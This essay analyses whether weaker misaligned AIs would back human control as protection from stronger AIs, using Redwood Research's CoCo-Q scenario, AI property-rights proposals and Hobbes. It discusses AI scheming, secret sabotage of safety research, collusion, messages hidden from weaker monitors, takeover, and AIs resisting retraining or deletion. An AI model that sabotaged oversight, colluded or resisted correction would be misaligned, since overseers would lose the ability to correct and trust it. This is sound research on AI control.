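# Would weaker misaligned AIs want human control to last as protection from stronger ones?

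## The question and the terms it needs

The question is whether weaker artificial intelligences (AIs) with unintended goals would want human control to last because it protects them from stronger ones. Many people who study AI risk expect every AI with unintended goals to do better if humans lost the power to control it, so any of them might join a revolt. But a weak AI that escaped human control would still face stronger AIs, and it might lose the only party holding them back.

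Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* includes a story about an AI company, a weaker misaligned AI and a stronger one. In 2028, the company, a leading AI developer, uses a model called CoCo-Q for nearly all of its software engineering. CoCo-Q has its own goals and would like to control the future, but it knows it has no reasonable chance of overpowering the company, let alone humanity. So it does its work most of the time and occasionally sabotages, in secret, research that might expose it or change its goals. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable model that is also misaligned, and an AI takeover eventually follows.

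Suppose also that CoCo-R shares no goals with CoCo-Q or with humans. Then CoCo-Q's sabotage has helped give control of the world to an AI that wants none of the things it wants. While humans were in control, they monitored CoCo-Q and might have retrained it. Now it is an outdated program taking up computers that CoCo-R could use for something else.

### Misaligned AIs, oversight and strength

A misaligned AI is one that acts on goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts goals that conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several other definitions, some about an AI's goals and some about its behaviour, and points out that they are easy to meet. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is already misaligned.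 Such an AI has little reason for conflict with humans, so the interesting cases are AIs whose goals humans would act to remove if they found them. An AI "wants" something, in the sense used here, if it picks actions that tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

Human oversight is the power of people to monitor, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. An AI can be misaligned and still be under oversight, as CoCo-Q is the whole time it is in use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system whose goals match its developers' will stay controllable, but one whose goals do not may also stay controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough.

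Oversight is one part of a human-enforced order, which also includes the laws and property rules that people enforce. The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a small model of how such an order restrains an AI that cares nothing for humans. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Its payoff is *S* if it steals and gets away with it, *E* if it buys, and −*P* if it steals and humans punish it, say by capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Getting away with theft is best for the AI and being punished is worst, so *S* > *E* > −*P*. Humans will punish the AI only if that leaves them better off than putting up with the theft. If it does, the AI can foresee the punishment, so it buys the zinc.

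At this stage, Thompson's model has a single AI facing the humans. If we add a second, stronger AI, the same threat of punishment also protects whatever the first one has bought. A human-enforced order might therefore have some value to an AI, even one that would gladly be rid of its own overseers.

"Weaker" and "strongest" refer to the ability to win a conflict with the other parties, and the capability gap is the difference in that ability between two parties. Test scores are a poor guide to this ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that much depends on an AI's permissions and its access to networks and computing power, so a middling model that runs a data centre could beat a smarter one that can only answer questions. A ranking can have many levels (the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* places humans below three grades of AI), but three parties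 are enough to raise the problem. In the story, the humans outrank CoCo-Q, but nobody knows whether they outrank CoCo-R.

### Why every misaligned AI might want human control to end

The standard argument has four steps:

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an AI that goes on running, keeps the goal it has and commands plenty of resources.
2. Humans can shut down any AI, retrain it or deny it resources, and they have reason to do so to a misaligned one.
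3. So human control stands in the way of every misaligned AI, whatever its goal.
4. So every misaligned AI gains if human control ends.

Researchers call the idea in step 1 instrumental convergence, and its best-known statement comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI built to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. An AI that maximises paperclips should expect fewer paperclips if someone rewrites it to minimise them. Each therefore has a reason to avoid the change, even if it does not value survival or power for its own sake.

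*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agent moving through a tree of choices. Power in this model means, roughly, having a larger set of possible futures to choose from. The agent's goals are random, to represent our ignorance of them. Under three of the paper's four definitions of power, the agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power than the one that gives it less. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power, and the theory makes no prediction about those.

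Thorstad objects that power can be useful to an agent that would not pursue it. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. The argument for catastrophe needs AIs that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading defences do not establish this. The objection is fair, and it applies to weak AIs as much as to strong ones, since an AI with modest goals and a few scruples might never compete for power. Even if we grant step 1, the conclusion does not follow for every AI.

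*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) summarises the usual argument, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans at any task. The argument assumes that AGI is able to disempower humanity, and concludes that it will because it has good reason to. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic versions of the argument rely heavily on the AI being able to take over the world easily and in many ways. If the AI lacks such easy options, it has to consider how bad a failed attempt would be and how good its best peaceful alternative is.

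For an AI that can take over by itself, step 4 follows fairly easily from step 3, because once the humans are out of the way it has nobody left to fear. For a weaker AI, the argument is missing a premise, that whatever comes after human control will treat that AI better than the humans did. Human control restrains all the AIs at once, so ending it would also free the weaker AI's rivals.

According to step 1, the strongest of those rivals, once free, would seek resources, including some that the weaker AI is using, and would guard against anything that might interfere with it, including the weaker AI. So the more firmly one believes in instrumental convergence, the more reason one has to think a weak AI should fear a revolt, even though instrumental convergence is supposed to make revolt attractive to it.

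Tarsney leaves open how far seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. In one example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. When agents want different things and will not give way, they cannot all have absolute power, and power becomes at least partly the ability to block others. Two AIs with different goals and one set of data centres are in this situation.

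None of this proves that a weak AI is better off under human control, since it may lose either way. It faces a choice between two dangers, and the answer depends on how likely each is and how much the AI stands to lose. It would presumably prefer that humans watch every AI except itself, which is a reason not to expect obedience even from an AI that wants human control to last. Such an AI might support oversight in general but still try to evade it. However, it is hard to evade oversight without also weakening it for other AIs. When CoCo-Q sabotages research that could reveal its own goals, it also weakens the research that could reveal CoCo-R's.

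### What a weaker AI could do

A weaker AI in this position has four courses open to it.

A misaligned AI can support human oversight. Redwood Research says this might involve showing humans that it has been hiding things from them, ending its sabotage of safety work, reporting security holes it knows about, and revealing the signals AIs might use to collude.

A weaker misaligned AI can instead join the strongest AI, for safety or for a share of the gains. It could help in ways as small as writing insecure software or deliberately doing safety research badly. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes supporting another AI's bid for power among the forms of problematic power-seeking, so an AI too weak to attempt a takeover can still be harmful.

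A weak AI can also ally with other weak AIs. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes how AIs with no loyalty to one another might still ally against humans. They could agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mix of all their goals, and hand their resources to it. But those AIs have roughly similar abilities. Weak AIs in an alliance would have to contend with humans, the strongest AI, and one another.

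Last, it can stay out, which means doing its work, drawing no attention and taking whatever the winner leaves. This looks cautious, and it may be the only real choice for an AI with very little influence. But Redwood Research argues that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete, so its bargaining position is strongest now and weakens the longer it waits.

### When supporting oversight would be the better choice

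Supporting human oversight looks better than the other three courses when four conditions hold:

1. The weaker AI's goals conflict with those of the strongest AI.
2. Humans can restrain the strongest AI, at least with help.
3. Humans leave the weaker AI something worth having.
4. The strongest AI cannot credibly offer it more.

The goals of CoCo-Q and its successor, CoCo-R, may not conflict. If CoCo-R wanted exactly what CoCo-Q wants, CoCo-Q could let itself be replaced and still get its way. Redwood Research considers it hard to say how often a successor would share its predecessor's goals. An AI that cares about its own operation or welfare cannot share that goal with a successor, whose equivalent goal would be about itself. And if training produces goals more or less at random from a wide range, two AIs will rarely end up with the same one. But a company may well build its next model much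 as it built the last, which would make a match more likely, so Redwood Research suggests changing major elements of the training, such as the data.

Human strength matters because a weaker AI that sides with humans gains nothing if they lose, and it makes a powerful enemy. In Thompson's model, the threat of punishment keeps an AI honest only up to a certain level of ability. Beyond that level, the AI can evade or undo anything a government tries, and humans do better not to try. So a weaker AI has reason to support human control only if the strongest AI is far enough ahead to be a threat, but not so far ahead that humans, even with help, can no longer control it.

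What humans would leave the weaker AI is perhaps the most awkward of the four. A misaligned AI that openly offers help must admit to being misaligned, which would lead humans to retrain it. If humans offer nothing in return, it has little reason to cooperate. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI with no cooperative option is left with the uncooperative one. Humans might be able to provide a better option easily. Redwood Research gives the examples of an AI that cares about some easily satisfied kind of personal well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare, which humans could advance even if that AI never ran again. AIs are not legal persons and cannot take anyone to court, so Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money on an AI's behalf. An AI might still not believe that humans would keep their side of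 a deal, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that humans' difficulty in making credible promises is a key bottleneck.

The strongest AI has the same difficulty. It may promise a weaker one a tenth of everything in return for help, but the weaker one has no clear way to hold it to the bargain once it has won. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep its word once it is stronger. Redwood Research thinks humans have a large advantage here because they already exist and can negotiate, whereas CoCo-R does not exist yet when CoCo-Q has to choose. That advantage is real when the models come one after another, but it shrinks a good deal when the weaker and the stronger AI are running at the same time and can exchange messages, because the stronger AI can then make offers too.

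By late 2026 that second arrangement is the usual one. Companies run small, cheap models beside far more capable ones, often within the same system, and increasingly let them act as agents, which use tools to carry out plans instead of only answering questions. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every seven months. It also noted concerns that agents might collude with one another, but found little evidence on this.

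It is less certain whether the models have goals worth rebelling for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions attempts at self-preservation, blackmail and copying themselves out of their developers' control, all in controlled experiments and under specific circumstances. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception, and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, chiefly that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. This judgment rates the evidence, not the probability of losing control, and covers systems available up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind the frontier.

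## What writers on AI have argued for and against it

In a February 2026 interview with AXRP, the writer Guive Assadi described a future economy with four ranks of worker. Humans are the weakest, and above them are three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability, which divide the work among themselves. Assadi thinks that if the stronger AIs took everything humans own, the A AIs would be alarmed, because they would then be the weakest party left and could be next.

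Fear of stronger AIs might lead a weaker AI to want human control to last, but Assadi's case was about property. Under Assadi's proposal, AIs with reasonably stable goals would have the right to earn wages, refuse work, own things and make contracts. In time they would do nearly all the work, and humans would live off their own land and shares. Assadi expects the AIs to let them, even once human labour was worth nothing.

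### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi puts the wealth of Alaska at roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, and Alaskans could not stop them by force. The other states hold back partly because their people care about Alaskans but mainly, according to Assadi, because the seizure would make people everywhere else fear for their own property, and work and invest less. Assadi also cites the Bolsheviks, who seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of this the seizures caused.

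Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that the AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do none. The A AIs still do some of the work, so they could watch humans lose everything without expecting the same to happen to them. Assadi replied that newer models will eventually do the A AIs' work better. By then the A AIs will have savings, so they will be in the position humans were in, owning things but producing nothing, and a rule that only workers may keep their property would hurt them too.

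That reply assumes that AI keeps improving long after it has overtaken people. If AIs could upgrade themselves forever, the A AIs would never become useless, but Assadi asks why humans couldn't then be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can design them for it and keep records of how they trained them. This seems right, and it weakens the argument, but only for AIs whose owners bother to upgrade them, and CoCo-Q's developer replaced it instead.

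Some AIs might expect never to become obsolete. Filan supposed that these top AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs 40 percent and humans none of it. Assadi answered that if the top AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might hold a general strike and refuse to work for the same wages, and the extra cost could outweigh the loot. Filan pointed out that the top AIs, unlike the 49 states, would be tempted to destroy the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so weaker AIs that saw the attack coming could blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Some repetitive work may also always suit small, cheap models, so an AI that destroyed the existing ones would have to build replacements.

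A threat to strike works only while somebody needs the strikers' work, and the A AIs are fairly safe during that time. The danger Assadi describes comes once they have become useless, when they have little leverage left except the power to destroy things. So a weaker AI that reasons this way has to help set up its protection early, and the protection must then last without its help.

It is also unclear whether anyone acts on a fear like this. Filan observed that humans still kill pigs, although by Assadi's reasoning they might stop to avoid setting an example for stronger AIs. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. The comparison is loose, because a future AI would not notice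 one person eating meat but could hardly miss the seizure of all human property. Still, it suggests that an AI that knows stronger AIs could treat it the same way will show restraint only if it also believes that its own choice affects what happens to it.

### Law as a promise to defend the weak

Assadi refers readers to the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether robots keep to a shared law than about what robots value. Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for low prices and safety from theft, and would hardly ask what its citizens value. Humans among far more capable robots would be in much the same position, and the A AIs eventually would be too.

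Whether robots would keep to such a law depends on what makes law stable. In a lawless group where no member is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition robs the rest until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Law ends this if a very large part of the group commits in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict.

That commitment holds for two reasons, neither of which depends on kindness. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority must win over a majority, which means approaching many others who could report the plot and who risk punishment if they don't. Second, if the plot succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob minorities, so many of them should expect some chance of being robbed next.

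This argument assumes less about the A AIs than Assadi's version does, since they need not become useless or feel sure that they are next. If enough potential members are unsure about their own future, the plotters will struggle to form a majority. A weaker AI whose support they need can stop the robbery by refusing to take part.

Power matters here, though, not the number of parties. Three AIs that are together as powerful as everyone else can plot far more easily than millions of people can, and an AI stronger than everyone else combined doesn't need to plot with anyone. Precedent may also make robbery more harmful to the robber without preventing it. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American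 offers and the wars against them grew costlier. Jackson did it anyway, partly out of racism and partly because the government lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

Filan worried that if one AI seized human property, others would have less reason to hold back, which could start a chain reaction. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, whether or not that is wise, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. A weaker AI would need capable allies to police a stronger one.

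An obvious dividing line between groups makes law less stable, and few lines are as obvious as the one between humans and AIs. Plotters normally have to sound out their allies, but if every AI already assumes that the others will side with AIs, none of them has to say anything that could be reported. The line also removes much of the fear of setting a precedent. AIs that had robbed the humans could treat it as a special case and stop there, because no equally clear boundary separates one AI from another. A weaker AI could then join in without feeling that it had endangered itself.

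A weaker AI might be wrong to feel safe from a stronger one. AIs come in numbered versions from a handful of companies, and developers routinely retire the old ones. "Obsolete models" would be a clear category for the stronger AI to turn on next.

Humans can blur the line between themselves and AIs. A wide range of different AIs, organisations that include both AIs and people, trade between the two groups and a single body of law covering both would all make it harder to guess who would side with whom. Assadi reaches a similar conclusion from the history of slave revolts, which have often ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. If humans deny AIs all rights, a coalition of AIs against humans becomes natural.

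### Rights that would give AIs something to lose

AIs currently own nothing, so they have no property to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes them more dangerous. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the developer has every reason to switch it off or reprogram it. A capable AI can foresee this and will resist, which gives humans more reason to strike first. Threatening such an AI with legal penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or reprogrammed.

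Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. Each side would then profit from trading with the other, again and again. Their worked example has three rounds. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 10 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. Every round of honest trade is worth 4 to each side, so three rounds are worth 12. Leaving aside the option of cheating on a single contract, the choice at the start looks like this, with the AI's payoff first:

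| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 10 | 12, 12 |

Both sides do best when both trade, but trading is safe only for a side that expects the other to trade too. If one side attacks, the other gets 0 by trading and 2 by attacking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein propose granting AIs the rights early, while humans could still refuse without consequence, so that AIs have reason to believe humans intend to trade.

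The game has two players, and its payoffs are only illustrative. The paper's division of AIs by power is more useful for thinking about weaker AIs. Humans can control a low-power AI whatever rights it has. A moderate-power AI could do humans great harm but would suffer losses in doing so, so trade can give it a reason to keep the peace. A high-power AI could win with almost no losses and has nothing to gain from human work, and rights make no difference to it. A moderate-power AI with money, contracts and a lot to lose might face another AI that is about to reach high power and will soon have no reason to respect that money or those contracts.

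Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It might also require them to log how they use computing power and to hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a model. These duties are meant to protect humans, but a moderate-power AI would benefit too, as long as they also bind stronger AIs. It might not mind the limit on self-improvement if, as Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, an AI has reason to fear the more capable systems it could create.

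AIs would also need a legal way to own things. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public registry would link everything it did to its human owners. No AI can do much without money and computing power, so the AIs in charge would guard the A-corp's assets closely from both their own subordinates and outsiders.

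Arbel and colleagues predict fairly directly that AIs would help restrain other AIs. They argue that A-corps that profit from trade have their own reasons to thwart rogue AIs, and could act together to defend the legal order if one of them turned on it. An AI outside the system would struggle even to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

This argument takes up only a few sentences of a long paper about liability, and it doesn't address free-riding. Every A-corp gains when someone stops a rogue AI, including those that did nothing, while those that fight it spend resources and take risks. A weak A-corp may do better to leave the fight to others. Governments avoid this problem by taxing everyone to pay for police and courts, which is another reason a weak AI might want a government to exist.

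### Supporting the law while resisting retraining

An AI could sincerely support property law and still resist any attempt to retrain it. The law these writers imagine limits what an AI may do to others without changing its goals. Retraining would change them, so the AI's savings would no longer serve the old ones. The AI might therefore regard retraining as a bigger loss than theft.

Assadi's proposal would give AIs the right to refuse work and keep their wages, so a company could no longer rewrite them when it liked. Humans would keep their property but give up much of their control. They would need protection, and the AIs would do the policing. If the AIs can do that without human help, an A AI has reason to leave humans their land and shares, but no particular reason to want them in charge.

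Arbel and colleagues try to narrow the conflict by arguing that an AI whose goals are about its A-corp loses little when someone switches off or replaces one copy, provided the A-corp survives and keeps its aims. They acknowledge that a copy that cares about its own survival may still resist shutdown, and that changing the A-corp's aims would frustrate the AIs running it. The A-corp itself is not secure either, because an owner who disliked what the AIs were doing with the money could pay it all out as dividends and close the business.

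A weaker AI might accept some forms of human oversight, even over itself. It could accept the reporting duties that Salib and Goldstein propose, if humans used the reports to punish crimes and not to correct the AI's goals. But Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans could credibly promise never to shut an AI down, and a promise not to retrain one seems open to the same doubt.

How much a weaker AI needs humans depends on who can make the strongest AI obey the law. In 2026 people control the courts, the police, the power stations and the data centres, so an AI that wants anyone to enforce a law has to rely on them. For now, wanting the law to last is nearly the same as wanting human control to last. This would change if AIs became able to enforce contracts among themselves.

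### Whether the strong AIs would include the weak ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, think AIs could have all the law they need without including humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first question whether there will be several comparable AIs, since one might get ahead of the others and take control of the world. A weaker AI would then have nobody to bargain with, and its only chance would have been to help humans prevent the takeover.

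In the AXRP interview, Assadi put the risk of something like human extinction at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the 5 to 10 percent comes from the possibility that one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, outgrows the rest of the economy so fast that it no longer depends on the rest. Assadi accepts that property rights cannot solve this case.

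Even if several strong AIs exist, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, one of them could take human property without leading the others to expect that it would rob them, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not look like a thief to other farmers. Assadi's case depends on the A AIs expecting exactly that. But the analogy has only two kinds of creature, with an enormous gap between them. If there are many grades of AI, an A AI that watches the C AIs rob the humans cannot tell where the C AIs draw the line between those they would rob and those they would not.

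In an analogy that supports the opposite view, Assadi says that Amazon does not rob a person selling ice cream on the beach, although the seller may have no idea how Amazon's contracts and software work. Both trade under the same law, each at the level it can manage. But ants cannot understand an offer, so people do not trade with them. The clearest case Assadi accepts of a people losing everything to rational conquerors is the Tasmanians, who were far behind the British settlers in technology and had never shared a legal system with them.

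Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a shared legal system would be enough. They imagine a city where humans and mice live under the same law from the first day. The law gives the mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which they make by running over a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans will still end up with almost all the real power.

A weaker AI would resemble the ice cream seller more than the mice, since it understands contracts and can complain when someone breaks one. The seller, however, is safe from Amazon mainly because Amazon cannot defeat the courts and the police. Without them, the seller would have to rely on Amazon's goodwill, or on its fear of what its other trading partners would think. Assadi uses the analogy to show that humans could be safe among AIs, but it is better evidence that a weaker AI should want some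 enforcer more powerful than the stronger AIs.

AIs may also have ways of trusting each other that humans lack. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds for treachery, redesign themselves to make inspection easier, or oversee the building of a third AI that represents them all. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a deceptive one. Assadi doubts that this would work perfectly even among AIs, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in an AI they build together. Assadi adds that less sophisticated parties might lack the skill to design or inspect such an AI.

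That last problem may decide the matter for a weaker AI, because a strong AI can probably inspect a weak one better than the weak one can inspect it. The strong AI might confirm that the weak one means to keep a bargain, but the weak one cannot confirm the reverse, because the strong AI's mind is larger and more complicated. The weak AI could ask a second strong AI to check, but the two strong AIs might gain more by cheating it together. An AI with hardly any bargaining power should also expect its goals to get hardly any weight in a joint successor, though even that might be better than retraining.

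Strong parties could also shut out weak ones without any special technology, because they talk to each other more. For example, two rival industrial nations might both want to colonise a tribe's land. The nations hate each other, so the tribe's leader offers to help one of them trap the other. But the leader meets each nation only occasionally, while the nations meet each other constantly. Both learn of the offer and use it as leverage in other talks. The rival nation then makes a better offer, and the two agree to exploit the tribe together. This could happen without either nation bearing the tribe any ill will, because the tribe was absent from most of the negotiation.

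Humans would be in the tribe's position among AIs that can exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one. A weaker AI would not, or at least not for the same reason. Small models often run faster than large ones, so it could keep up with the pace, but it might not be able to follow the content. Strong AIs could hide messages in ordinary text or computer code that only an equally capable reader would notice, so a weaker AI could take part in a conversation and miss them. It also needs something to offer. Humans may have the most use for a partial report of what the strong AIs tell each other, because they follow even less of it.

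Real colonial powers cooperated less than the two nations in the story. They raced one another for territory and fought wars over it, and local peoples sided with one power against another, sometimes to their advantage. So strong parties do not always combine against weak ones. But it is harder to name peoples who ended up better off for having tried to play the powers against each other. If strong AIs were rivals, a weaker AI would at least get competing offers, though the commitment problem would apply to all of them. Human control could help the weaker AI by preventing any of the strong AIs from winning outright.

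## Hobbes's case for a sovereign when the parties are unequal

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the best-known argument that parties who fear one another should want an enforcer above them all. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, he argued that people without a government would live in such danger that they should accept almost any ruler able to keep the peace. If that carries over to AIs, a weaker misaligned AI has a strong reason to put up with human control. But Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal, and AIs may not be.

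### The argument among equals

In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argues that people differ in strength and cleverness, but too little to make anyone safe. The weakest person can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others who are in the same danger. Hobbes thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate.

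People with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence, an old word for distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. An AI may not care about its reputation, but competition and distrust would be enough to cause conflict. Distrust can start a war even between parties that are content with what they have. Each knows that the other might attack, so the safest course is to strike first and keep subduing others until nobody left is a danger. Even people with modest aims have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and will become more powerful than anyone who only defends.

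Neither promises nor alliances solve the problem. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers two people who each promise to do something for the other later. Whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and may be helping an enemy. In chapter 17, he argues that a small alliance gives no security because a few extra fighters on the other side can defeat it. A large one may win a war, but its members then have no common enemy and start fighting each other. The same could happen to a group of AIs that unite to end human control, if that is the only aim they share.

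Hobbes's solution is for everyone to give their right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. This sovereign has the combined strength of all its subjects, and they keep their promises because they fear it. The agreement is only among the subjects. Hobbes stresses in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, that the sovereign promises them nothing, so they can never accuse it of breaking its word.

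### What changes when one party is much stronger

In Hobbes's argument, equality gives everyone, including the strong, a reason to want protection. It also explains why nobody already enforces promises, since he says no power able to do so can exist where all are equal.

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) applies Hobbes's theory to AI agents that learn by trial and error, and sets out a prisoner's dilemma that shows what happens without a sovereign. In it, two parties get 3 each if both keep the peace and 1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each party gets 1 more by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1. If a sovereign imposes a penalty greater than 1 on any attacker, peace becomes the better choice for both, and each gets 3.

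Now suppose one party is so much stronger that open war would give it 3.5 and the weaker party 0.5. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | Without a sovereign | With a sovereign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two equals | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Weaker party | 0.5 | 3 | +2.5 |
| Stronger party | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

The weaker party now has more to gain from a sovereign than an equal would, and the stronger party would be better off without one. The figures for the unequal pair are only illustrative, but a small advantage would not turn the stronger party against a sovereign, since war must be worth more than 3 to it before that happens.

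Long also considers the stag hunt, which Salib and Goldstein use to model trade between humans and an AI. In this game, parties attack only out of fear, so a party with nothing to fear would leave the others alone unless its strength also made conquest more profitable than peace. Whether a weaker AI needs protection therefore depends on both what the strongest AI wants and what it can do.

Hobbes recognized that the argument doesn't apply to someone with overwhelming strength. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", he derives God's right to rule from God's irresistible power, and adds that a person with such power would have the same right. In his account, people agree to set up a sovereign only because none of them could take control by force. If one of them could, there would be no reason for that person not to rule everyone else at will.

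Hobbes's defence of keeping promises fails at the same point. In chapter 15, a character called the Fool says it is reasonable to break a promise when you benefit from it, especially if it would make you so powerful that you no longer had to fear anyone. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a war of all against all without allies, and nobody will knowingly ally with a promise-breaker. This gives a weaker AI a good reason to keep its word, but it gives none to an AI that can survive alone.

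Even if people are naturally unequal, Hobbes argues, everyone must be treated as an equal, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. But an AI that loses nothing when the others refuse peace can ignore their terms. Hobbes's observation that people without a government discover who is stronger only by fighting may help his case more. The strongest AI might not be sure that it is the strongest, and it could lose everything if it fought and was defeated.

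Hobbes's case can apply to AIs of unequal strength, but it requires that the strongest AI could lose to some combination of other AIs and humans. As long as that is true, even the strongest AI has some reason to accept an enforcer, and the weaker ones have more reason to.

The philosopher Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), also pointed out that people may all prefer having some sovereign to having none and still disagree about who it should be. Weaker AIs with different goals could easily have this problem, and would have to solve it while hiding their plans from the humans. Human control already exists, so an AI that supports it does not have to persuade the others to accept a new sovereign.

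### How long a weaker AI would stay loyal

In chapter 21 , *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, because protection is the reason for having a sovereign. He adds in *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth* that someone who loses that protection "may seek it anywhere". In *A Review, and Conclusion*, he says that an ordinary subject may go over to a conqueror once the enemy's guards and garrisons control the subject's means of life.

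For an AI, the means of life are the computers it runs on. A weaker AI that reasoned like Hobbes's subject would support humans while they controlled its data centre. Once the strongest AI took control of it, the weaker AI would be free to submit. It might switch even earlier. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes says that people too weak to defend themselves, even united, are like a small company of soldiers surprised by an army, and may run away or surrender, whichever seems more likely to save them. Support from weaker AIs would therefore be least reliable when humans needed it most. A weaker AI that expects the others to surrender has good reason to surrender first.

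Hobbes's subjects also keep some rights against their own sovereign. Nobody can give up the right to resist being killed, because people made the agreement in order to stay alive. Even a justly condemned criminal may fight the executioner. On the same grounds, a misaligned AI could want human control to last and still resist deletion. If it cares mainly about its goals, it could resist retraining too.

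Hobbes also says that people need not confess to a crime unless they are sure of a pardon. Redwood Research's proposed deals require such a confession from the AI, so a promise of pardon would be the natural solution, if the AI could believe the promise.

How humans treat an AI matters too. Hobbes distinguishes a captive in chains, who owes the captor nothing and may escape or even kill him, from a servant, who has promised obedience in return for some freedom. An AI that humans isolate and trust with nothing is in the captive's position. That may be the right way to treat a dangerous system, but a Hobbesian would not expect loyalty from an AI treated this way.

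### The strongest AI as the sovereign

A sovereign can also come to power by conquest. According to Hobbes, people who choose a sovereign do so from fear of one another, while people who surrender to a conqueror do so from fear of the conqueror, and both kinds of sovereign have the same rights. If weaker AIs only need somebody to keep the peace, the strongest AI could do it, and its strength might make it better at the job than humans.

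Hobbes argues for having a sovereign but says much less about which one to have, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use him to show that weaker AIs would side with humans. However, the same chapter gives a reason to be wary of conquerors. Someone who surrenders without a promise of life is spared only until the victor decides what to do with them. Surrender becomes safe once the victor accepts the loser's promise of service and trusts the loser with some freedom, which the victor will do only if it wants something from the loser.

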